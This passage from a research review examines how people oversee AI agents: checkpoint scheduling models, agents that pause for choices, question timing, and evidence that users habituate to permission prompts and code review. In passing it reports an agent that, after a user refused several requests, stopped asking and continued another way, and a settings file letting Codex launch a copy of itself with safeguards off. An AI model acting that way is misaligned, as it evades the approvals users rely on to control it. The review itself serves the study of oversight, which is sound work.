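Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for the time a person can expect to spend. Suppose the person has confirmed that everything up to step *i* is right, and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C*(*j*) + *P*(*i*, *j*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*i*, *m*) × [*D*(*i*, *m*) + *K*(*m*) + *R*(*m*, *j*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

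where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* that could be the first wrong one. The terms are:

- *C*(*j*) is the time it takes to confirm the work at step *j*.
- *P*(*i*, *j*) is the chance that all the steps after *i*, up to and including *j*, are right.
- *V*(*j*) is the expected remaining time from a correct step *j*, using the best choice of next checkpoint. It is zero after the person has confirmed the last step.
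- *F*(*i*, *m*) is the chance that step *m* is the first wrong one, which means that the steps between *i* and *m* were right and *m* was not.
- *D*(*i*, *m*) is the time needed to inspect the steps one by one, from *i* + 1 to *m*.
- *K*(*m*) is the time needed to tell the agent how to correct step *m*.
- *R*(*m*, *j*) is the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*.
- *V*(*m* − 1) is the expected remaining time from the last correct step, because the redone work can go wrong again.

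The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the task because it takes the same time under any schedule. The correction time *K* doesn't affect the choice of schedule either, because the person has to correct each error eventually. A program can find the best schedule by working backwards from the last step, storing the best next checkpoint for each possible starting point.

### A worked example with two steps

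An example task has two steps, each with a 0.8 chance of being right. Confirming, inspecting a step, and redoing a step each take 1 unit of time. The example leaves out correction time.

Start with the second step. Let *x* be the expected time once the person knows that step one is right. They confirm the final result, and there is a 0.2 chance that they must inspect step two, have it redone and face the same situation again:

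*x* = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + *x*), so *x* = 1.75.

Now let *y* be the expected time if the person checks only at the end. Step one is the first wrong step with a chance of 0.2, and the person then inspects one step and the agent redoes two. Step two is the first wrong step with a chance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the person then inspects two steps and the agent redoes one:

*y* = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + *y*) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75), so *y* = 2.95.

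Finally, let *z* be the expected time with an extra check after step one. There is a 0.8 chance of moving on to step two, and a 0.2 chance of repairing step one and starting again:

*z* = 1 + 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + *z*), so *z* = 3.5.

The extra check wastes time here. If redoing a step costs 5 instead of 1, *x* rises to 2.75, and the other two equations become

*y* = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 10 + *y*) + 0.16 × (2 + 5 + 2.75), so *y* = 5.95

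*z* = 1 + 0.8 × 2.75 + 0.2 × (1 + 5 + *z*), so *z* = 5.5.

| Cost of redoing a step | Check at the end only | Extra check after step one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.95 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5.95 | 5.5 |

The extra check becomes worthwhile when the cost of redoing a step exceeds 3.2. It prevents the agent from building its second step on a faulty first step, which matters more when steps are slow to redo.

These figures assume that the person keeps the same schedule after an error. The full formula allows for a switch to the better schedule, which would lower the 3.5 in the first row to 3.39 but wouldn't change which schedule is faster.

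In longer tasks, the number of checkpoints depends heavily on the agent's reliability. Zhou and colleagues calculated schedules for a 16-step image-editing task. When each step had at most a 70% chance of being right, the schedule had a checkpoint after nearly every step. At 99%, it had only the one at the end. When they made a few steps in the middle less reliable, the checkpoints clustered there.

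### The experiment with 48 people

To test the schedules, Zhou and colleagues built a simulated agent whose speed and mistakes they could control. They based the mistakes on real failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item. Each of the 48 participants supervised the agent in three kinds of task, once with a check only at the end and once with the model's checkpoints as well. The two runs of each kind of task had different content but an error in the same position. A seventh run contained no error, so people would not expect one every time.

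| Task | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Check at the end only | With checkpoints | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 272.9 s | 225.3 s | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 233.3 s | 215.9 s | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 313.5 s | 264.5 s | 15.6% |
| **All tasks** | | | **264.7 s** | **228.9 s** | **13.5%** |

People spent more time confirming in total with checkpoints, but each confirmation was 38% shorter because they had fewer steps to think about. Diagnosis time fell by 17% and redo time by 22%.

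The benefit of checkpoints depended on where the error was. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because the person had confirmed several stretches of good work and a check at the end would have found the error almost as soon.

The average saving would probably be different in real use. The overall comparison covers 144 pairs of runs, three for each participant, and leaves out the error-free run because it had no matching run. At the accuracy shown in the table, about a third of all runs would contain no error, and extra checkpoints would only add time to those runs. But first errors should tend to come early. With 12 steps and 91% accuracy, 46% of first errors would fall in the first four steps and only 22% in the last four, which would make checkpoints more useful than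 in a study that spread its errors evenly.

The researchers probably calculated much of the agent's reported working time from fixed step times, without making participants sit through it. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, but the six paired runs alone would take almost 25 minutes at the reported average, and the agent's working time made up 78% of that average. The time people spent confirming and diagnosing, which was less than a minute per run, is more direct evidence of their behaviour.

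Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred checking only at the end and two had no preference. Most (77%) did not find the intermediate checks disruptive. Some expected fewer checks on tasks they considered trivial, such as shopping, even though the agent made more mistakes per step in shopping than in the other two tasks.

The experiment did not include a check after every step, so it shows only a preference for a few checkpoints over none. Zhou and colleagues compared other frequencies only in simulations, where they placed checkpoints at random. Simulated tasks took longest with very few or very many checkpoints. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which suggests that the number of checkpoints matters more than their exact positions when all steps are about equally reliable.

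### When a check misses the error

In the model, a person who checks the work always sees whether it is correct, but people in the first study missed an error in five of the 40 runs.

These five cases were less clear-cut than accepting an obviously wrong answer. In two, the agent booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, which some travellers would prefer. In the other three, all in Overcooked, participants saw that the result was bad but did not find the first wrong step. The agent carried on after its mistake, and they expected it to correct itself. Still, these participants knew they were there to look for errors, and in experiments with errors planted in finished work, people often missed about half of them.

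Missing an error at a checkpoint can cause more trouble than missing one at the end. In the model, everything up to a confirmed step counts as correct, so if something goes wrong later, the person searches only the steps after it. For example, someone who approved a faulty first step will look for the problem from step two onward.

The two-step example also shows that the fastest schedule of checks may not be the one that avoids the most mistakes. Suppose each check reveals a fault only half the time, independently of the other checks, and a person who notices a bad final result searches the whole record. A person who checks only at the end would then accept a faulty result in about 21% of runs. An extra check after step one lowers this to about 16%. But in the original model checks never miss a fault, so the recommended schedule is to check only at the end when a step can be redone quickly.

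The experiment measured time and preference, so it cannot show how well checkpoints protect people from harm. Although 83% of participants agreed that intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors, they were judging from a simulation in which nothing harmful could happen. The formula also assumes that the agent can redo any step. Once the agent has sent an email, a checkpoint is too late, but a user asked to approve the action beforehand could have stopped it. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money, privacy and other considerations to the model, and making some checkpoints compulsory before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

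### Pausing when there is a choice to make

At a checkpoint, the person judges the agent's work. An agent can also stop to ask what the person wants, and they can often answer without inspecting anything. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) built a browser agent for blind and low-vision people that pauses when several options fit the request.

Peng and colleagues first gave an ordinary agent to four blind or low-vision people for a week. The agent reported completing 484 of their requests. In 182 of these (38%), it had made a choice that belonged to the user, because the request left something out or several options fitted equally well. For example, one person asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent picked one of several flavours at the same price. When the researchers discussed a sample of these tasks with the participants, they found that in 95% of these situations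 the person had never realised there was a choice.

At every step, Morae generates questions about possible ambiguities, such as whether several products match, and tries to answer them from the user's request and the web page. If something important is still unclear, it collects the details the user needs to decide, then pauses and presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader.

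Ten other blind or low-vision people compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator and with TaxyAI, the open-source agent on which Morae was built:

| Average per participant | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the person's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Time | 56 s | 87 s | 129 s |

All ten participants preferred Morae to the other two agents, even though they took longer with it. They spent the extra time making decisions that the other agents had made for them, so a model that only minimised time would have penalised Morae's main benefit.

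The pauses may not explain the whole improvement, because Morae also played sounds for each action and confirmed when a task was finished, while Operator showed its work as a stream of pictures that a screen reader could not read. Sighted users would probably gain less because they can see more of the alternatives themselves, although the people supervising Operator on manipulative websites did not always look.

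Morae had difficulty recognising when to pause. In a separate test on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause, about 60% of its pauses came at the right step of a task that needed one. It made 70% of the pauses it should have made, compared with 59% for Operator. Morae succeeded more often than Operator on tasks that required a pause (66% against 51%), but less often on tasks that did not (45% against 56%). Their overall success rates were almost equal, so the value of a pausing agent depends on how many of a person's requests contain a real choice. Both systems date from 2025, and newer models may be better at judging when to pause.

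One participant was happy to let the agent work alone but thought others might want it to pause more often, and suggested letting users choose how often it pauses. Another wanted to know how confident the agent was in its suggestions.

### How soon the agent needs the answer

An answer that helps an agent a lot at the start of a run can be useless near the end. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured this without human participants in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). They removed a piece of information from a task, let the agent start, and supplied the missing piece at a set point in the run. The table shows the share of short tool-use tasks the agent solved in at least one of three attempts. "Goal" means the request did not make clear what to produce, and "input" means it did not say which data to use.

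| When the missing information arrived | Goal | Input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learned its goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as one that had known it from the start. By 70%, the information no longer helped. This fits the large savings from catching early errors in the checkpoint experiment, and it supports settling the goal while the person reviews the plan.

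Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through a task, but the gain at that point was only three percentage points and the samples were small. In a set of programming tasks, learning about rules and limits even 90% of the way through raised success from 56% to 68%, perhaps because an agent can often adapt finished code to a new rule.

When the agents could choose whether and when to ask, they asked late or not at all. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models now have successors, so the exact rates are out of date.

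An agent that asks early can still be selective about what it asks. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited agents to between one and three optional questions per customer-service task, with simulated customers. They measured the demand on customers' attention by counting one point per question, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was unnecessary. The limits reduced this demand by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of the task score they earned with unlimited questions.

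When each proposed question also had to pass a check against the customer's earlier answers, the measured effort fell by another 13% with little loss in score. People took part only as raters. They compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions and judged which one took more effort. Excluding ties, their judgments matched the measure 75% of the time. This supports using the measure to compare questions, but it does not show how real customers would answer them.

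### Asking someone who is busy elsewhere

Checkpoint schedules depend on the agent's progress, not on what the person is doing when the request arrives. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had other work to do. Thirty participants solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The agent was set up to enter two wrong values in each column of 16.

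Participants used three interfaces. One was an ordinary chat window, and another added a small display with a running text summary. The third, Sidekick, had a display that turned yellow, orange and then red as the agent's actions kept failing. The agent paused by itself when the display turned red. Sidekick also replayed the agent's recent work when the person came back.

An average of 2.51 wrong entries remained at the end of a session with the chat window, 2.32 with the text summary and 1.31 with Sidekick. With Sidekick, people did not switch to the agent more often or spend significantly longer watching it, and they did no worse at arithmetic. Chang and colleagues provide more direct evidence of protection than the checkpoint experiment because they counted the errors people left in place. But Sidekick combined colours, pictures, spoken summaries and automatic pauses, so the study cannot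 show how much the pauses contributed.

The text display may have done some harm by looking reassuring. One participant said its unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine", and another could not read the text while doing sums. Participants using the text display had the lowest total scores of the three groups, though the difference between them and those using the chat window was not reliable.

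People often turn to something else even when the wait for an agent is short. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), 16 people made videos or web applications with an agent that typically kept them waiting a little over a minute. With the ordinary interface, they switched away from the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits. Some answered email or shopped, then had to keep checking whether the agent had finished or needed their input.

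Pu and colleagues tried an alternative to interrupting the user. Their side panel, Sidecar, listed decisions the agent had made that the request had not specified, and suggested ideas to explore. The agent kept working, and the person could ignore the list. People left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits with Sidecar, and six participants noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still running. One realised that the agent was building the wrong game and intervened.

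However, participants rated mental demand at 5 out of 7 with Sidecar, compared with 2.5 without it. Suggestions too far ahead of the agent's current work were especially tiring, and a designer without a coding background had no use for questions about algorithms. Pu and colleagues did not measure whether Sidecar reduced errors in the finished work, and five participants said their interest was partly due to novelty.

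People who run several agents may receive requests from all of them. Grouping these requests would suit the two Magentic-UI users who wanted several questions in one interruption, but it could delay an urgent decision, as *Calm Agent* (2026) points out. A question can wait for the next break if it is about the format of a report, but not if the agent is about to miss a booking deadline.

### Interruptions while the person does the work

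Research on interruptions predates AI agents, and much of it concerns tasks that the person leads, such as writing or programming, while the software decides when to offer help. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Iqbal and Bailey, who found that holding notifications until a natural break in a task can reduce frustration and speed up people's reactions. These results don't transfer directly to agents that work on their own, because a good break for the person may come long after the agent needs an answer.

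Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested the idea of natural breaks with 15 professional programmers in their everyday work. Over five days, an assistant offered 229 unrequested suggestions for improving code, at three kinds of moment:

| When the suggestion came | Suggestions | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the programmer saved a finished set of changes | 155 | 52% | – |
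| After an unclear request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the programmer had rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Programmers were most receptive to suggestions when they had just finished a piece of work. One said they were "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code". Another said a suggestion right after a rejected edit felt "like advertisement".

The assistant offered different help at each moment, though. It reviewed the code after finished changes, but after a rejected edit it offered more of what the programmer had just turned down. Timing therefore explains only part of the difference, perhaps a small part. Opening a suggestion doesn't mean the programmer used it or that it was right, and only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable. The number of active users fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth, so the later figures come from people who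 were willing to keep using the assistant.

In an earlier laboratory study, a coding assistant disrupted programmers even when its offers of help were well timed. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 programmers three versions of the assistant. Compared with a version that only answered requests, one that offered help at task boundaries reduced the time people needed to understand its responses, but it also interrupted their work and left them less aware of what the AI was doing. A third version also offered help unprompted, but it showed the assistant's cursor moving through the code and let people hold conversations beside particular lines. Participants found this version less disruptive.

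How much a badly timed message matters also depends on the person and the task. In *Pro²Assist*, a 2026 study of step-by-step guidance for physical tasks, three participants noticed messages that came mid-step but did not mind them, because most were early reminders of what came next. A participant who already knew the task was less patient with late messages and saw no use in waiting for instructions on a short, simple step.

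## How attention changes with repeated use

Yan's participants answered at most 18 requests, but a developer using a coding agent may answer dozens or hundreds every day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Evidence from daily use shows that people let more actions through as they gain experience. There is much less evidence on whether they also miss more mistakes.

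### What a 93% approval rate covers

The often-repeated figure that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Both times, the company was arguing for letting a model review the agent's actions instead of the user.

Anthropic did not report how many of the prompts were harmful or how many of the harmful ones people refused, so neither figure shows how often people caught them.

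The figures also leave out actions the agent takes without asking. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands. Many of these rules were very broad, such as allowing anything that starts with "python". If impatient users stop getting prompts, the approval rate among the remaining users could even fall. Changes in who gets prompts, and for which actions, could also have contributed to the rise from 93% to 97%.

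Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they are not simply approving everything. A plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean that the user wants a small change.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic also ran an experiment that measured whether people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

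Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the commands, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of them. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

This looks like habituation, but the comparison is between different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Someone who reads every prompt slowly may never reach the fiftieth, so the late group could have contained more fast clickers from the start.

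Even if repetition caused the whole decline, it would explain few of the misses, because most people approved the dangerous command even when they saw it early, before they had much time to get tired. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 179 would have caught it and 874 would have missed it.

The catch rate is far below the 60% in Yan's experiment, perhaps because bad requests were much rarer. But the tasks also differed, and Anthropic's testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic did not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused.

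Data from real sessions suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. However, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

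### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
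| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

One explanation for the rise in automatic approval is that people get tired of the prompts and stop checking. Anthropic favours the explanation that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. On this view, the rise in interruptions is a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* described the increase in the same figures as small, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

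Interruptions would probably rise under either explanation. A person who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing a request, but after switching to automatic approval, they can stop it mid-run only by interrupting. A study would have to count refusals and interruptions together to determine whether people object more or less overall.

Turns may also get longer as users gain experience. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a prompt from a novice typically set off five actions, and a prompt from an expert 12. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, as judged by a model reading the session, which is not the same as experience with Claude Code. But if new and experienced users differed in the same way, the interruption rates would work out as follows:

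new users: 5 interruptions in 100 turns of 5 actions = 1 per 100 actions

experienced users: 9 interruptions in 100 turns of 12 actions = 0.75 per 100 actions.

Interruptions per turn would have almost doubled while interruptions per action fell by a quarter.

People often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to carry on alone.

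The experienced group is also unusual. Anthropic published the figures for automatic approval on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, and may have wanted more automation from the beginning.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each step. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The employees may have intervened less because the agent had improved and there was less to correct.

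### Figures from other companies

OpenAI has described similar habits in users of its coding agent Codex, but hasn't broken them down by experience. Trębacz and colleagues report that frequent requests lead some people to switch to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox, and others to approve commands they don't fully understand. They found one settings file that gave Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with safeguards off. Their 99% approval rate is for the automatic reviewer, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 93% or 97%.

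The makers of the code editor Cursor give the same reason for automating approvals. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyses Claude Code activity at companies that use Jellyfish's software. It classes supervision as low when a person is active for no more than 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 9% of the shortest 90% of turns and in 83% of the longest 0.1%. But Jellyfish counts a turn as over whenever the person does something, so a turn can only become long if the person leaves the agent alone. The data also doesn't show whether the person was interrupting the agent or giving it more information.

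### Code reviewers over seven months

The study that comes closest to following individuals over time is about code review rather than permission prompts. A coding agent can submit a finished set of changes to a shared project as a pull request, which a person reviews before the changes become part of the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 such reviews from about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents.

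Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and compared the earliest tenth with the latest:

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the changes | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained only comments, which is why the approval rates look so low compared with Claude Code's. The researchers split each person's reviews into two halves and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. In the second half, 52% of reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

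In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about all code. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller either.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers learned that they could trust the agents, a growing workload pushed them towards approval, or they became habituated. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload, mainly because comments declined most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. They argue that reviewers who had only become more trusting would have kept inspecting the code just as thoroughly.

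Fewer comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers read less carefully. If the agents' code improved, a reviewer who read every line would also approve more and comment less. The comparison with human code can't rule this out, because better agents would raise approvals only for agents' code. Reviewers may also have learned to write better instructions for the agents, which would improve the code in their own projects. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and that rising approvals would be rational if the agents had improved.

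The typical delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The delay includes the time a pull request spent waiting, so the increase doesn't show that people spent longer reading.

### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners directly. They held their interviews between June and August 2026, usually for 30 to 45 minutes. Half of the 18 interviewees worked in Sweden, and 14 used AI assistants every day. The researchers grouped the answers into themes and built their survey on these, distributing it through industry contacts, Reddit and social media. Of the 115 respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and they could describe their habits in more than one way:

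| How people handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

The 47.7% figure is self-reported. On another question in the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, so the wording clearly affected the answers. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

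Some interviewees paid less attention to permission requests as they saw more of them. One had been quite concerned about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another clicked through repeated prompts without looking closely. A third complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds" and sometimes turned the prompts off. A deadline had a similar effect on one person, who had three hours left to deliver some work and was "not going to read anything". However, one interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

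People may also be saving their attention for the requests that matter. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which suggests that many people overestimate how well they pick out dangerous requests.

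In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found less sign of selective attention. They surveyed developers in August and September 2026 and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. For six of the seven types, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported this more often than others did.

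Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Some actions leave no trace in the code, such as when an agent writes a good program but also reads a password file and sends it elsewhere.

The survey also offers a rough test of Anthropic's view that experienced users replace approvals with other kinds of oversight. If that view is right, developers who gave their agents more freedom should have overseen them more in other ways. Wu and colleagues found no link between how much freedom developers gave their agents and the safeguards they used. Developers who allowed more freedom also tended to review the remaining requests less closely. However, the developers reported their own behavior at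 a single point in time, so the survey can't show whether that behavior changed.

Most developers (57%) said they followed their agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a bad approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% had intervened because of a risky or destructive command. Watching seems useful mainly for keeping the agent on course, and it may be a poor substitute for approving commands beforehand when a single command can quickly do damage.

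### Four kinds of oversight

Approving actions is only part of how developers supervise agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. They identified four kinds of oversight:

- Developers set limits in advance, for example by configuring the agent before giving it a task.
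- They settle the plan together with the agent.
- They monitor the agent while it works.
- They review the result afterwards.

A developer who approves fewer actions may be relying more on other kinds of oversight. For example, someone who has limited an agent to one folder has less reason to read every request to edit a file there. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 50.5% of respondents set limits in advance, 69.2% interrupted or redirected the agent when necessary, and 52.3% checked the result at the end. But 40.2% said they sometimes let the agent run with little active monitoring.

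Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, although code that passes its tests can still contain silent defects. They conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

### Older research on warnings

Researchers studied how people respond to security prompts long before AI agents existed. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it. But attention to warnings isn't always so low. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users ignored about a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing, but 70% of those about insecure connections. Firefox users ignored only a third of the warnings about insecure connections,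 so the browser's design probably made a difference.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to measure the same people's attention to warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined with repetition and partly recovered between days. In a separate three-week experiment, people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the apps' permissions. They heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance.

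These results may not carry over to agents. A browser shows much the same warning each time, while an agent's requests contain different commands, which could slow habituation. However, the box around the command usually looks the same, and the command may reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a short, routine-looking command that runs a setup script. Approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Of 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that did not tell the user enough. These reports cannot show how often such prompts lead to harm.

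An agent's request also follows from a task the user has just assigned, so the user can judge it against what they asked for. The user also has more reason to approve it, because refusing can delay work they want done. And refusing may not stop the agent. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way.

### Telling fatigue from better supervision

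*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time. This would be a useful warning sign of weakening supervision, but disagreement also falls when the agent makes fewer mistakes, and it can rise while supervision gets worse. Suppose harder tasks raise the share of turns needing correction from 10% to 30%, and a user goes from interrupting 5% of turns to interrupting 9%. If every interruption corrects a mistake, the share of mistakes the user corrects falls from 50% to 30%.

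To separate the explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people and know which actions were wrong:

| As a person gains experience | If attention wears out | If supervision changes form |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions stopped, by any method | Falls | Stays level or rises |
| Time spent reading risky requests | Falls | Stays level, while time on routine requests falls |
| Interruptions soon after a mistake | Become rarer | Become more common |

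No published study appears to have tracked how often the same people catch an agent's mistakes over a period of weeks. Yu and colleagues followed individuals for months but did not know which code was faulty. Anthropic's testers each saw a command known to be dangerous, but only once.

Combining the two designs looks feasible. Anthropic's method of changing only the text of a prompt would let researchers place an occasional dangerous request in people's ordinary work, with their consent and without running anything harmful. Researchers would also need to test people who have switched prompts off, for instance by showing a simulated harmful action in the agent's live output and recording whether anyone stops it.

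## Where real people differ from simulated approvers

Researchers build a simulated user by giving a language model a persona and a goal, then having it read the agent's messages and reply. In some tests, it also comments on the agent's plan or approves or rejects its actions. The results predict how an agent will do with people only if people would have given similar answers.

### Magentic-UI's simulated users

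In 2025, Mozannar and colleagues used simulated users to estimate how much a person can help Magentic-UI. They ran the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching the web, coding and working with files.

The agents ran on GPT-4o. Two kinds of simulated user could comment on the plan, help when the agent asked, and answer the question themselves if the agent produced no answer. Neither had any tools. One ran on o4-mini, which does better than GPT-4o on many tasks. The other ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for solving each question. The researchers instructed this second user to guide the agent without revealing the answer, but it revealed the answer in about 6% of tasks.

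| Simulated user | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help | Requests in each of those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – | – |
| Stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Side information | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

The accuracy figures correspond to about 49, 69 and 84 correct answers. Side information added 35, but the agent asked for help in only about 16 tasks, so at least 19 of the extra correct answers must have come from something else, such as comments on the plan or chance differences between runs. The simulated user also gave its own answers in 18% of tasks, or about 29, so some of the improvement may have come from a model that had read the solution and simply answered the question.

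### Is this the least that people would add?

Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any time, not only when the agent asks. People also score 92% on GAIA by themselves, so someone who took over every question could add far more than either simulated user did.

But people would also have to use their opportunities well. The simulated user with side information had a written solution and nothing else to do, whereas people often give an agent a question because they don't know how to answer it. In the observed sessions, some users let through results they had doubts about. Human feedback can also make results worse, as when edits to a sound plan made the alarm task fail more often, so a gain of 12 or 22 percentage points can't be the least that feedback from real people would add. The claim that it is a minimum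 is more plausible for an attentive expert than for the average user.

Collaborative Gym, one of the frameworks that inspired this test, has one condition with simulated users and another with real people. Real users preferred work done jointly with an agent to the work of a fully autonomous agent in 86% of comparisons for travel planning, 74% for data analysis and 66% for writing about related research. They were judging finished results, so these percentages don't measure how many of the agent's errors people caught.

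### People and models as customers

The most detailed comparisons come from customer service. In the benchmark τ-bench, an agent handles requests to a shop or an airline, and a model plays the customer. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers instead, with three people for each of the 165 tasks. They compared these conversations with ones between 31 simulators and the same agent.

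Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar study on 18 of the shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Both teams found that simulated customers were much more polite:

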